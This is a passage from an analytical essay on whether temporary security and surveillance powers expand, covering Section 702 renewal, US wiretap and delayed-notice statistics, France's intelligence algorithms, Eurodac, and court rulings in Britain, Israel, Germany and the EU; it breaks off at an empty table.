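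If Congress does nothing, the programme should end when the certification does. The government would then have to return to the ordinary FISA procedure, which requires probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent, a very large change for a programme with about 350,000 targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, on 6 June the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees had already asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies list what they might lose and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would shift the decision from Congress to the president, who would not need to set an expiry date.

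The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, which supporters of Section 702 see as a reason to renew it quickly. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to renew it before the handover and warned that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress asking for a renewal.

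A coalition of 27 groups sent a letter asking congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and Congress had not voted to restore the section by 4 December.

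Attaching an extension to the defence bill makes it harder to defeat, because members are reluctant to vote against that bill. Congress did this in December 2023, and it extended the Patriot Act provisions through spending laws in 2009 and 2019. An expiry date forces a separate vote on a power only if the power comes up in its own bill. When the extension is part of a bill worth several hundred billion dollars, a member who objects to warrantless searches has to vote against soldiers' pay to oppose them.

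### Counting the decisions

An extension that only adds time is strictly a form of widening, but the table below records it as unchanged so that changes of substance stand out. Unchanged extensions of a year or less count once per power, because the British orders alone would otherwise dominate the count. A power revived after a gap of a few days counts as renewed. Where one law treated provisions differently, as in 2006, each part counts separately.

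| Power | Renewed unchanged | Narrowed | Widened | Narrowed and widened | Made permanent | Lapsed or repealed | Revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, terrorism act of 1974 | yearly and half-yearly orders | 1998 | 1976, 1989 | 1984 | 2000 | | |
| Britain, Coronavirus Act | six-monthly votes | 2020–21 | | | | 2022 | |
| US, Patriot Act | short extensions; 2011 | 2006 (two provisions), 2015 | | | 2006 (14 provisions) | 2020 | |
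| US, Section 702 | stopgaps; 2012 | 2018 | | 2024 | | 2026 | |
| Canada, investigative hearings | | | | | | 2007, 2019 | 2013 |
| Australia, ASIO powers | short extensions; 2006 | | 2014 | 2020 | | | |
| Germany, act of 2002 | 2015 | | 2007 | 2011 | 2020 | | |
| France, emergency powers | short extensions | May 2016, December 2016, 2017 (four powers) | July 2016 | 2015 | 2021 | 2017 (emergency) | |
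| **Total (39)** | **10** | **8** | **5** | **5** | **4** | **6** | **1** |

Only two of the eight powers, the Coronavirus Act and Canada's investigative hearings, ended on their first expiry date, and Canada brought its power back. Legislatures renewed the other six at the first opportunity. Of all 39 decisions, six (about 15 percent) ended a power.

Of the 18 renewals that changed the substance of a power without making it permanent, eight narrowed it, five widened it and five did both. This fits poorly with the idea that each crisis adds to the powers left by the last. A small cut and a large addition count equally in these figures, though, and the narrowed powers were often very broad to begin with, as in France. The four decisions to make a power permanent matter more than one would expect from their number, because no further renewal was needed. British governments, for example, have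 not needed a vote to keep their main terrorism powers since 2000.

This count covers known cases rather than a random sample of temporary powers, so it probably misses some that expired quietly, though nobody can say how many. Britain had at least one such power. In 2006 Parliament allowed police to hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days before charge, but it had to renew that limit each year. In January 2011 the government let the order lapse, and the limit returned to 14 days.

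The decisions are also not independent of each other. The French ones all followed the same attacks, and a legislature that has renewed a power three times is more likely to renew it a fourth. The result also depends on how powers are counted. If each of the Patriot Act's 16 temporary provisions counted separately, that one law would add 14 permanent powers and two lapsed ones, and permanence would look like the usual result.

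Whether a power lapsed was related to who controlled the votes. In three cases a power lapsed although the security agencies wanted to keep it: Canada in 2007 and the United States in 2020 and 2026. Each time, the government could not pass a renewal with its own votes. Canada had a minority government, in 2020 different parties controlled the two houses of Congress, and in 2026 the Republican leadership needed Democratic votes and had lost the support of some of its own senators. Governments in Britain and Germany usually had reliable majorities, and the powers there continued until the legislature made them permanent. Australia's government went from lacking the votes to having a reliable majority between 2003 and 2006, and the term granted rose from three years to ten.

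The timing of votes only partly supports the argument that legislators renew powers for fear of blame. France restored house searches within a week of the Nice attack, and Canada revived its hearings just after the Boston bombing, which fits that argument. Germany, however, widened its powers in 2007 and made them permanent in 2020 because an expiry date in January was approaching. Australia's ten-year renewal and the first US renewal of Section 702 also came when no recent attack at home was driving the vote. An expiry date can itself prompt an extension by putting the bill on the agenda, though opponents of the power still get their way if their colleagues fail to agree.

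## Whether lists of permitted purposes and crimes grow

A legislature can widen a power without changing its expiry date by adding to the crimes or purposes it covers. People who expect exceptions to widen usually expect the additions to become less serious, moving from terrorism and murder towards ordinary offences. Four powers have long enough records to check this: US wiretaps, US searches that the police reveal only afterwards, the algorithms that France runs on communications data, and Eurodac, the EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers.

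### More crimes on the list, fewer wiretaps

The US Wiretap Act of 1968 banned listening in on private conversations, but it let investigators do so with a judge's order, or before getting one in an emergency, if the crime they were investigating was on a list. For federal agents the list is closed, like the AI Act's Annex II. It originally had seven lettered paragraphs, which covered espionage, treason, murder, kidnapping, robbery and drug dealing, but also bribery in sport, bankruptcy fraud and illegal payments to union officials.

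The list now has about twenty paragraphs. Counts of the individual offences vary because some entries name one section of the criminal code and others a whole chapter. Congress added obscenity in 1988, chemical weapons and a set of terrorism offences in 2001, price-fixing and other antitrust crimes in 2006, and the theft of medical products in 2012. Congress has repeatedly widened the list, but the added crimes have not become steadily less serious. Terrorism is more serious than nearly everything on the original list, and price-fixing is at least as serious as fixing a boxing match, which the original list included.

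The largest widening came in 1986, when Congress extended the act to electronic communications such as email and let federal prosecutors seek an order to intercept them for any federal felony, whether or not the felony was on the list. The list has since limited only the interception of speech, so it protects less as people type more of what they used to say. The rule for state police has been loose from the start, because it lets states allow wiretaps for several named crimes and for any other crime "dangerous to life, limb, or property" that carries more than a year in prison.

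Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Drugs were the most serious offence under investigation in 887 of them, or 51 percent. Adding a mixed category that includes some drug-related offences brings the total to 83 percent, so the share for drugs is between 51 and 83 percent. Conspiracy accounted for 7 percent, and homicide and assault for about 6 percent.

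Drug dealing was on the list in 1968, so its dominance among wiretap cases today does not come from a longer list. Most wiretaps in the early 1970s concerned illegal gambling, but few people would say that their use has since shifted towards less serious crimes.

Wiretap use has also fallen. In 2015 judges authorised 4,148 wiretaps, 3,292 of them for drugs. Over the next ten years the number for drugs fell by 73 percent, while the number for everything else went from 856 to 848. Some of the drop in drug wiretaps may be relabelling, given the mixed category. The totals also depend heavily on the Drug Enforcement Administration, which reported 1,157 wiretaps in 2024, when it cleared a backlog of old cases, and 416 in 2025.

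Wiretaps have become less useful, too. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of the wiretaps reported for 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them. The average wiretap cost about $93,000, which gives police a reason to save wiretaps for bigger cases even if the statute allows them in smaller ones.

### A search power that never had a list

Section 213 of the Patriot Act of 2001 covers delayed-notice warrants, which critics call "sneak and peek" warrants. They let officers enter a house while the owner is out, look around, and tell the owner weeks later. EFF highlighted that federal courts received 11,129 requests for these warrants in fiscal year 2013, of which 51 (less than 0.5%) concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. Campaigners often cite these figures as evidence that a terrorism power has spread to ordinary crime.

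Defenders of section 213 object that it was never a terrorism power, and the text supports them. It applies to searches for evidence of any federal crime. A judge can allow delayed notice with only reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice would do harm, for example by prompting a suspect to flee or destroy evidence. Federal appeals courts had also accepted delayed notice before 2001, in a 1986 case about a methamphetamine laboratory and a 1990 case about a cocaine factory. Drug investigations were therefore the original use of the power, and Congress wrote an existing practice into national law with section 213.

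The 51 terrorism cases show a gap between how the government justified the law and what the law allowed. The government presented the Patriot Act as its answer to the September 11 attacks, but the act included a general search power. The same thing happened with the right to silence in Northern Ireland in 1988, when ministers talked about terrorists but the order covered every suspect. Such a gap can matter as much as a widening, since legislators might have rejected or limited the search power if the government had described it as mainly a tool for drug cases. But better drafting would have closed the gap, and because it exists from the day a law passes, it is not evidence that clauses grow.

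The growth in the number of warrants is harder to dismiss. Federal courts received 18,229 requests for delayed-notice warrants in the year to September 2022, plus 10,180 requests to extend the delay, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2022*. Even without the extensions, that is 64 percent more than the 2013 total. Judges refused 55 of the warrants and modified 17. Drugs accounted for 71 percent of the warrants, fraud for 7 percent and weapons for 6 percent. These were the top three categories, so terrorism must have accounted for less than 6 percent.

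The power has widened in that police use it far more often, but the figures show no drift towards lesser crimes. A drift could still go undetected, because a request labelled "drugs" may concern a cartel or someone with a small amount.

Congress meanwhile tightened the section, which had originally allowed a delay of any "reasonable period". In 2006 it set a normal limit of 30 days, with extensions of up to 90 days each. It also ordered the courts to publish the annual reports from which all these figures come. In 2022 judges set a delay of 30 days in 63 percent of the warrants they granted and 90 days in 79 percent of the extensions, so the new limits seem to have become the standard terms.

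### France's algorithm for finding terrorists

France has the clearest case of a list that grew. A law of July 2015, passed six months after the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, let the intelligence services use a technique known as "the algorithm". Software scans connection data (who contacted whom, when and from where) as it passes through phone and internet networks, and flags patterns that officials have chosen in advance. An office under the prime minister runs the software and must immediately destroy any data it does not flag. To identify a person whose data is flagged, the service that requested the scan needs another authorisation. The CNCTR, an independent commission that oversees surveillance, gives its opinion on both the scan and the identification.

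The 2015 law allowed this technique only to prevent terrorism, and only as a trial. Parliament made the technique permanent in 2021 and extended it to URLs, the full addresses of web pages people visit. In 2024 it added two purposes, countering foreign interference and threats to national defence, on trial until 1 July 2028, according to the CNCTR (2025) and the Senate. A 2025 law against drug trafficking added organised crime. At each step, Parliament could cite the one before, as the theory of shifting baselines predicts.

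France also offers evidence against widening by interpretation. A URL shows which server a person connected to, which is connection data, but often also what they read there, which is content. The CNCTR and the data protection authority both classified URLs as mixed data within months of the 2015 law, so the services could not treat them as connection data. In 2020 the services told parliament that the technique had produced limited results partly because the data was too narrow, and parliament allowed them to use URLs the next year. Sweden's parliament loosened its surveillance limits in much the same way.

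*Contribution extérieure sur la loi* (Levain, 2025) describes another case, in which the commission, the CNCTR, caught an overly broad reading of a permitted purpose only after the fact. The paper is the brief that La Quadrature du Net sent to the Constitutional Council against the drug trafficking law. One of the less specialised intelligence services obtained information that another service had collected for foreign policy purposes. The first service had no right to conduct surveillance for those purposes itself, and justified its request as preventing collective violence. The CNCTR found in its 2021 report that none of the information concerned violence.

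### What the Constitutional Council struck down, and what parliament did next

Levain had argued that the Council approved the algorithm in 2015 because the law was confined to terrorism and excluded the content of communications, and that parliament had since dropped both limits. On 12 June 2025, the Council struck down the article on organised crime (decision 2025-885 DC). It also struck down the 2021 URL rules, which had been in force for almost four years. The Council can review a law before the president signs it, but nobody had asked it to review those rules when parliament passed them.

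The Council's reasoning gives less support to a limit on purposes than the result suggests. According to the Sénat's *Actualisation de la programmation militaire* (2026), a summary by the upper house's law committee, the Council objected that URLs allowed a large-scale analysis of data that could reveal the content of communications, and that the law did not regulate their use closely enough. That objection does not imply that drug trafficking is too minor a reason to scan a network. In its own commentary, quoted by the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a group of eight members of parliament who oversee intelligence, the Council said it did not intend to ban URLs for good. It wanted parliament itself to define the permitted data more precisely, and not leave the protection to the CNCTR.

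The government reintroduced both measures in a bill of 8 April 2026 that updated the military budget. The Sénat's committee noted that the passage on organised crime was almost identical to the 2025 version. Opposition members of the Assemblée nationale objected that organised crime had no place in a bill on military planning. The Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire* (2026) records that deputies adopted the final text on 1 July. The bill became law on 16 August, ending the ban on URLs after 14 months.

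The law, printed in the Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026), is stricter than the one it replaced in several ways:

- Officials may use a URL only if it leads to material related to the threat, if there are serious reasons to think that people use the page for the threat, or if its technical features reveal one.
- The CNCTR has 30 days to examine a new algorithm, or 45 if it uses URLs, instead of 72 hours.
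- A request to renew the authorisation of an algorithm that uses URLs must show again that using them is necessary and proportionate.
- The CNCTR has direct access to all the data that an algorithm uses, and not only to the data that officials collect after an alert.

Parliament also limited the new purpose, which covers organised crime only where it involves trafficking in drugs, weapons or explosives, or laundering the proceeds, and only for offences that carry ten years in prison. The ten-year threshold is a weaker limit than it appears, because French law already punishes the ordinary transport or possession of drugs for supply with up to ten years. The main limit is therefore the requirement that the crime be organised.

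On 1 July 2029 the law is due to return to terrorism alone. The same article gave foreign interference and national defence an extra year by cancelling their earlier expiry date. The use of URLs has no expiry date and will remain available against terrorism. The government must report to parliament on organised crime by January 2029, six months before the vote it will need to keep the power. The law also required a report on foreign interference "before 1 July 2026", a deadline that had passed more than six weeks before the law existed and was probably copied from the 2024 act.

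Use has lagged behind the legislation. The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement counted eight algorithms since 2017, six of which were still running in May 2026. Each takes about 18 months to design, and not all have given the results the services hoped for. Levain complains that parliament kept extending a technique whose usefulness nobody had shown in public. The complaint is fair, since the law went from one permitted purpose to four while the number of working algorithms stayed in single figures.

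The number of algorithms is a poor measure of reach because a single one can scan a whole network. Levain cites a 2021 opinion by the data protection authority that the planned system would copy data on all phone calls and internet access in France to a state facility. The parliamentary delegation rejects the term "mass surveillance", arguing that the services see only the alerts and nobody builds a lasting database. Both descriptions can be true, since the software processes nearly everyone's data but officials identify few people.

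Supporters of the extension do not accept that it moves to less serious crimes. A speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale said that organised crime groups, and drug traffickers in particular, have enormous funds and pose a systemic threat to the rule of law. In March 2025, France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2025), had warned of a dangerous tendency to extend exceptional measures from terrorism to other offences. That warning was about freezing suspects' assets, but the commission also expressed concern about the algorithm in the same statement.

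### Fingerprints taken for asylum claims

Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, began operating in January 2003. Its founding regulation, from 2000, allowed governments to use it only to check whether a person had already applied for asylum in another member state, which might then have to deal with the claim. In 2013 EU lawmakers gave national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, the right to search the database from July 2015 to prevent or investigate terrorism and other serious crimes.

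A serious crime here means any of the 32 offences on the European arrest warrant list that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years. The list of crimes in Annex II of the AI Act is shorter and omits fraud, so police may search asylum seekers' fingerprints in a fraud case but may not scan a crowd for a suspect.

EU lawmakers attached conditions to police access. Police must first search their own databases and those of other member states, a separate authority checks each request, and routine comparisons are forbidden. In 2016, the first full year of police access, police forces made a few hundred searches, while asylum and border authorities submitted more than a million records.

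The next regulation, passed in 2024 and applicable from 12 June 2026, lowered the minimum age for taking biometric data from 14 to six and added facial images. It also made the control of irregular migration a purpose of the database. These changes widened the text of the law itself, without courts or officials having to interpret the existing wording more broadly.

Eurodac is an example of function creep in the strict sense, because police gained access to a database created for asylum paperwork. Its use did not spread from grave cases to lesser ones, since its original purpose involved no grave cases. Police access is limited to serious crimes, but the people they can search had to give their fingerprints because they asked for protection, and most of them are suspected of nothing. When a state reuses an existing database, comparing the seriousness of the old and new purposes leaves out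 most of the objection.

### Were the new purposes lesser ones?

| Power | Change in the text | Change by interpretation | Change in use | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretaps | 7 paragraphs to about 20; any federal felony for email since 1986 | little room, since the list cites sections of the criminal code | 4,148 in 2015, 1,735 in 2025 | no major category |
| Delayed-notice searches | none in purposes; time limits tightened in 2006 | none needed | 11,129 requests in 2013; 18,229 in 2022, without extensions | no list to shorten |
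| French algorithms | one purpose to four | overseers refused to treat URLs as plain connection data | eight algorithms since 2017, six still running | URLs for 14 months; three purposes due to end in 2029 |
| Eurodac | asylum only, then police access, then migration control | none needed | a few hundred police searches in 2016 | none |

Only the French algorithm comes close to the predicted slide towards less serious crimes. Its permitted purposes grew from terrorism to drug trafficking, though parliament added two purposes of comparable gravity in between. None of the four has reached offences as minor as dog fouling and littering, for which some British councils once used surveillance powers. Lawmakers seem to add equally serious purposes as often as less serious ones, choosing whatever crime worries them at the time. The additions to the American list match the crimes in the news in each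 decade fairly closely.

The pace varies widely. France extended its algorithm in 2021, 2024 and 2026, or about once every four years. EU lawmakers have extended Eurodac's purposes twice in the 23 years since it opened. Section 213 has gained no new purpose in 25 years because it was broad enough from the start that nobody needed one. Counting amendments therefore makes a narrow clause that a legislature later extends look worse than a broad one that never changes, even if the narrow clause still permits less.

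The money and effort a power requires may explain the trend in its use better than the length of its list of permitted purposes or crimes does. A wiretap is expensive and an algorithm takes a year and a half to build, and neither has multiplied. A delayed-notice warrant mostly requires some paperwork from an officer, and requests for these warrants grew by more than half in nine years. If this explanation is right, the use of live facial recognition should grow similarly once a police force owns the equipment. Four powers, chosen because they were already controversial, are not enough to prove the explanation.

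Removals are the rarest event in the table. Congress has kept adding crimes to the wiretap list since 1968 but has removed no major category, and an offence that prosecutors never use does no visible harm by staying there. In France, only a constitutional court has removed anything, and parliament restored it. If the French parliament lets organised crime, foreign interference and national defence drop out of the algorithm law on 1 July 2029, it will be the first time any of these four lists has been shortened by design.

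## Whether courts hold the boundary

When a government goes further than an exception allows, the people affected can ask a court to stop it. Judges may enforce the limit or interpret the law in a way that lets the government continue. A ruling against the government rarely settles the question, because ministers can ask the legislature for a new power within weeks. What happens after each case is therefore better evidence of whether the limit held than the ruling itself.

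### Detention without trial in Britain

After the attacks of September 2001, the British government wanted to lock up foreign terrorism suspects whom it could not deport because they risked torture at home. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects liberty, did not allow this. Ministers therefore declared a public emergency and suspended Article 5 through a derogation, which permits only what the emergency strictly requires. Parliament passed the detention power in two weeks and set it to expire after fifteen months, with yearly renewal from then on. The government detained sixteen people under it, several of them in Belmarsh prison in London.

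The detainees' case went through three British courts, as the European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for the detainees. Eight of the nine judges accepted that al-Qaeda's threat amounted to a public emergency. Lord Hoffmann disagreed, writing that "the real threat to the life of the nation" came from laws such as this one.

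A majority nevertheless found the detention disproportionate, because the scheme did not fit the danger ministers described. It left out British suspects, although some of the threat came from them. It let foreign suspects go free if they left for another country, even one as close as France, where they could go on plotting. Its wording also covered supporters of groups unconnected to the declared emergency.

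British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the Lords cancelled the derogation and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. Eight of the detainees stayed locked up until March 2005, when Parliament replaced detention with control orders. These let the home secretary restrict a person's movements and contacts on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. According to The Conversation's *What's the difference between TPIMs and control orders*, early orders could confine someone at home for 18 hours a day, sometimes after a forced move. Control orders were milder than prison, but ministers could also impose them on British citizens. The Lords had objected that the old power singled out foreigners, so the government made the new one apply to everyone.

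Later rulings limited control orders. In 2007 the House of Lords held that an 18-hour curfew amounted to detention, and in June 2009 it held that suspects must be told enough about the secret evidence to answer it. *Anti-terrorism control orders*, an article written shortly before the 2009 ruling, concluded that the litigation had forced important changes but left the system essentially intact.

In 2011 the new coalition government replaced control orders with Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures (TPIMs). The Home Office's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny of the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* (2016) lists the tighter rules: a higher standard of proof, a closed list of restrictions, a two-year maximum, and prior permission from the High Court except in urgent cases. Parliament later loosened some of these rules. In 2015 it again allowed the government to move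 suspects up to 200 miles from home, after the official threat level was raised because of the war in Syria, but it also raised the standard of proof. According to Human Rights Tracker's *Counter-terrorism*, Parliament lowered that standard in 2021 and extended the maximum from two years to five.

Ministers have used the power sparingly. The UK Parliament's *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* (TPIMs) (2026) lists two notices in force at the end of November 2025. A 2023 act created a similar power against people working for hostile states, but the government had not used it by April 2026, according to the Home Office's *State Threat Prevention and Investigation Measures* (2026). Suspects' access to lawyers is still in dispute. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation reports that the government rejected his call to impose no new TPIMs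 until every subject without private means had a funded lawyer for the court review.

No British government has gone back to detaining terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge, so the limit the House of Lords set in 2004 has held for more than twenty years. Since then, Parliament has tightened and loosened milder powers several times, and these changes have followed elections and threat levels more closely than court rulings.

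### Phone tracking in Israel

In March 2020 Israel's security service, the Shin Bet, began using a counter-terrorism database to find people who had been near Covid patients. The database, known as "the Tool", holds location and call data on every phone in the country, and most Israelis first heard of it that month. The Israel Democracy Institute, in *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, counts four legal arrangements in five months. The first uses had no legal basis. A week later the government issued emergency regulations, which it then replaced with a cabinet decision. Parliament passed a statute in July.

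On 19 March 2020, Israel's Supreme Court ordered the tracking to stop within five days unless parliament set up committees to oversee it, and parliament did so on the last day. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), decided on 26 April, the court held that a law letting the cabinet give the Shin Bet tasks serving "essential national security interests" could cover a virus, but only in the face of a severe and imminent danger to citizens. The ruling widened the law's reach by interpretation, since the Shin Bet's job had been to stop terrorists and spies.

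However, the judges accepted the wider reading only briefly. They reasoned that urgency had excused the government from asking parliament in March, but that this excuse grew weaker with each extension, so the tracking needed its own temporary statute to continue beyond April. Chief Justice Esther Hayut warned of a slippery slope towards invasive tools used without justification. Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, thought it remarkable that a court was willing to halt a major public safety programme during a global emergency.

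The July statute limited each authorisation to 21 days and required the government to consider alternatives. According to *Tracking Citizens* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), ministers renewed the authorisations more or less automatically and made little effort to develop a civilian alternative because the Tool was already there. About 40 percent of the orders to isolate proved unjustified on examination, partly because the Tool could not tell one floor of a building from another. The Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported that tracking alone had found 7 percent of cases by December 2020.

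On 1 March 2021 the court left the statute in place but ruled, by six votes to one, that the government had applied it too broadly. From mid-March the Shin Bet could track only patients who refused to cooperate with health investigators. The ruling changed less than it appears to, because ministers had promised almost the same restriction in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court limits Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*, and the tracking's share of contact tracing had already fallen from about half to a tenth.

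The statute expired in July 2021. When the Omicron variant arrived that November, the government brought the tracking back through emergency regulations that lasted five days and covered only suspected carriers of the new variant. Civil rights groups sued, and on 2 December the court rejected their petition, as Cyprus Mail reported in *Israel's top court rejects petition against Omicron phone tracking* (2021). The judges relied partly on classified data that the petitioners could not see. The same day, the government let the regulations lapse, apparently because too few members of parliament would vote for a new law.

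### Police data analysis in Germany

Police in the German state of Hesse use a platform called hessenDATA to search many police databases together. A 2018 state law allowed them to do this as a precaution against serious crime. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on complaints against that law and a similar one in Hamburg. GFF, a civil rights organisation, and several other groups had brought the complaint against the Hesse law.

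The Federal Constitutional Court found two separate intrusions on privacy, according to its summary of the ruling, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Police reuse data they collected for other reasons, sometimes about victims and witnesses. The software also produces new knowledge, because combining records can produce something close to a full profile of a person.

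The judges allowed the analysis under conditions that get stricter as a law permits more kinds of data and methods. If a law limits both so tightly that officers learn only what they could have found by hand, police need only respect the purposes for which they collected the data. When a law allows every kind of data and method, police need specific facts that point to a danger to life, physical safety or liberty. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg set hardly any limits on data or methods, so the strict standard applied and both failed it.

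The court assessed what the laws allowed rather than what the police did. Officers in Hesse described a fairly restrained practice, and unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible, but the judges replied that the wording already permitted self-learning systems and predictions about how dangerous a person is. Police can widen their use of a broad law as the technology improves, without asking parliament. Judging a law by what it allows lets a court object before that happens.

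The court immediately voided Hamburg's clause, which police there had never used. It kept Hesse's clause in force until 30 September 2023 under stricter conditions because the clause mattered to the work of the state's police, who used it thousands of times a year. Hesse passed a revised law before the deadline. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would draft a legal basis for his state's own system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria passed its law in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg followed in 2025. The ruling set stricter conditions for using the software, and other states used those conditions as a guide to writing laws that would survive in court.

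### Live facial recognition in Wales and London

South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017 without a statute specific to it. Over about two years, the force used the system some 50 times and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces. Its watchlists included wanted people and suspects, as well as anyone "of possible interest" to its intelligence work. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, sued the force. He lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020.

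According to the summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the facial recognition cameras. The force had also failed to make reasonable enquiries into whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the judges held that the two uses Bridges complained about were proportionate, since the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor.

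The judges also refused to multiply that minor effect by the number of people scanned, reasoning that a very small harm does not become more serious because others suffer it too. On this approach, a system that briefly scans half a million people is as easy to justify as one that scans ten. The German court instead treated the large number of innocent people in the data as a reason for stricter rules. Much of the legal argument about scanning crowds depends on whether courts take the number of people into account, because the harm to each passer-by is nearly always small.

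South Wales Police did not appeal. The court's order declared their use of the system unlawful "on an ongoing basis". Parliament passed no new law, and the force wrote a new policy and resumed using the system on the streets in 2022. London's Metropolitan Police wrote its own policy, which it revised in September 2024.

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, then challenged the London policy. Officers had stopped Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge after the system confused him with his brother, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. In April 2026 two High Court judges dismissed the claim in *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*. The policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, such as those at major events, and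 at locations where police have intelligence placing a wanted person. The judges thought these rules, together with approval by senior officers, met the objections in *Bridges*.

The hotspot rule is broad. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the police divide London into small hexagons and score each one on three years of crime data. A hexagon qualifies as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top quarter for its police district. Because the ranking is relative, about a quarter of each district would still qualify if crime fell by half everywhere.

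The claimants offered expert evidence on how much of London the policy covered, but the judges excluded it as irrelevant to whether the policy was lawful. In their view, a power's breadth does not make it unlawful as long as clear rules constrain it. *Bridges* therefore required the police to write down whom they look for and where, but not to reduce the number of people or places.

The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether scanning was necessary. They also declined to consider permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon, south London, because they thought the question speculative. Page expects the ruling to help those who want wider use, although Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

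### Europe's retained phone and internet records

In the dispute over phone and internet records, the court itself moved the limit. A 2006 EU directive, passed after the bombings in Madrid and London, required phone and internet companies to keep everyone's connection data for six months to two years so that police could use it against serious crime. The requirement did not cover the content of communications.

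The EU Court of Justice annulled the directive in April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. It objected that companies had to keep data on people with no link to crime, and that no judge or independent body had to approve police access. Many governments kept their national retention laws anyway, and Britain took only days to pass a new one in July 2014. In December 2016, in *Tele2 Sverige*, the court held that EU law forbids general retention for fighting crime, and that states may only require companies to keep targeted data, such as data from certain places or groups.

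Governments argued that nobody can tell in advance whose records an investigation will need. In October 2020, in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net and others, the court accepted part of this argument, ruling that a state may order companies to keep everyone's records if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the state can renew it while the threat persists. A court or independent body must be able to review it. The AI Act's exception for terrorist attacks later used almost the same description of a threat.

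France turned this temporary permission into a standing arrangement. In April 2021 its highest administrative court accepted that the terrorist threat justified general retention and told the government to reassess the threat regularly. That October the government ordered companies to keep the data for one year, and it has issued a new order every year since. Each order is temporary and can be challenged, but companies have kept the data continuously.

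The 2020 judgment had also allowed general retention of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection, but only to fight serious crime or serious threats to public security. In April 2024 the court went further in a case about Hadopi, a French agency that warned people whose connections were used to share pirated films. It held that a state may require companies to keep everyone's IP addresses to fight crime of any kind, if they store them separately from other data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life. Hadopi could usually match an address to a name without asking a judge. It needed prior approval only where repeated matches might reveal a person's interests, as they could after several warnings.

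| Year | Purpose for which the EU court allowed retention of everyone's data | Data covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | none for fighting crime | phone and location records |
| 2020 | threats to national security, for a limited time | phone and location records |
| 2020 | serious crime, for a limited time | IP addresses |
| 2024 | any crime, if stored separately | IP addresses |

Judges widened the exception for IP addresses from serious crime to film piracy in less than four years. They argued that the IP address is the only lead for many online offences, so a ban would leave the offenders unpunished. This is reasonable, but the same argument would apply to any power that offers the only way to solve a minor crime.

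The court was stricter about phone and location records, which reveal more. In an Irish murder case in April 2022, it held that police may not use records kept for national security to investigate ordinary crime, however serious. The EU case law therefore widened from terrorism to petty crime mainly for the data the judges considered least revealing.

### A secret reading of "relevant"

In the United States, a court that sits in secret loosened a limit on government surveillance. Section 215 of the Patriot Act covered business records "relevant" to an authorised terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the FISA court accepted that almost every American's phone records were relevant because analysts could find a terrorist's contacts only by searching the complete set. Phone companies then gave the National Security Agency daily records of their customers' calls.

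Only government lawyers appeared at these hearings. More than a dozen judges renewed the order about every 90 days, yet none wrote a full explanation of why the law allowed it until August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. The American Civil Liberties Union could then sue, because it was a customer of one of the companies and could show that the agency had its records. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the programme went beyond the law. The judges reasoned that the word "relevant" no longer limits anything if it covers every record that might one day become useful. The government argued that Congress had approved its reading by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011. The judges rejected this because Congress could not have endorsed, without a public debate, an interpretation that many members and the whole public did not know about.

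The appeals court did not order the collection to stop, because the section was due to expire within weeks. The USA Freedom Act then left the records with the phone companies and made the agency request them by specific number. The act allowed six months for the change. In June 2015 a judge of the secret court disagreed with the appeals court and approved bulk collection until that period ended in November. The agency gave up the replacement programme in 2019 after receiving records it had no right to collect.

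### Replacement and delay

Courts ruled against the government in each case below, and a replacement followed every time.

| Power | Time from start to ruling | What replaced it | How the replacement differed |
|---|---|---|---|
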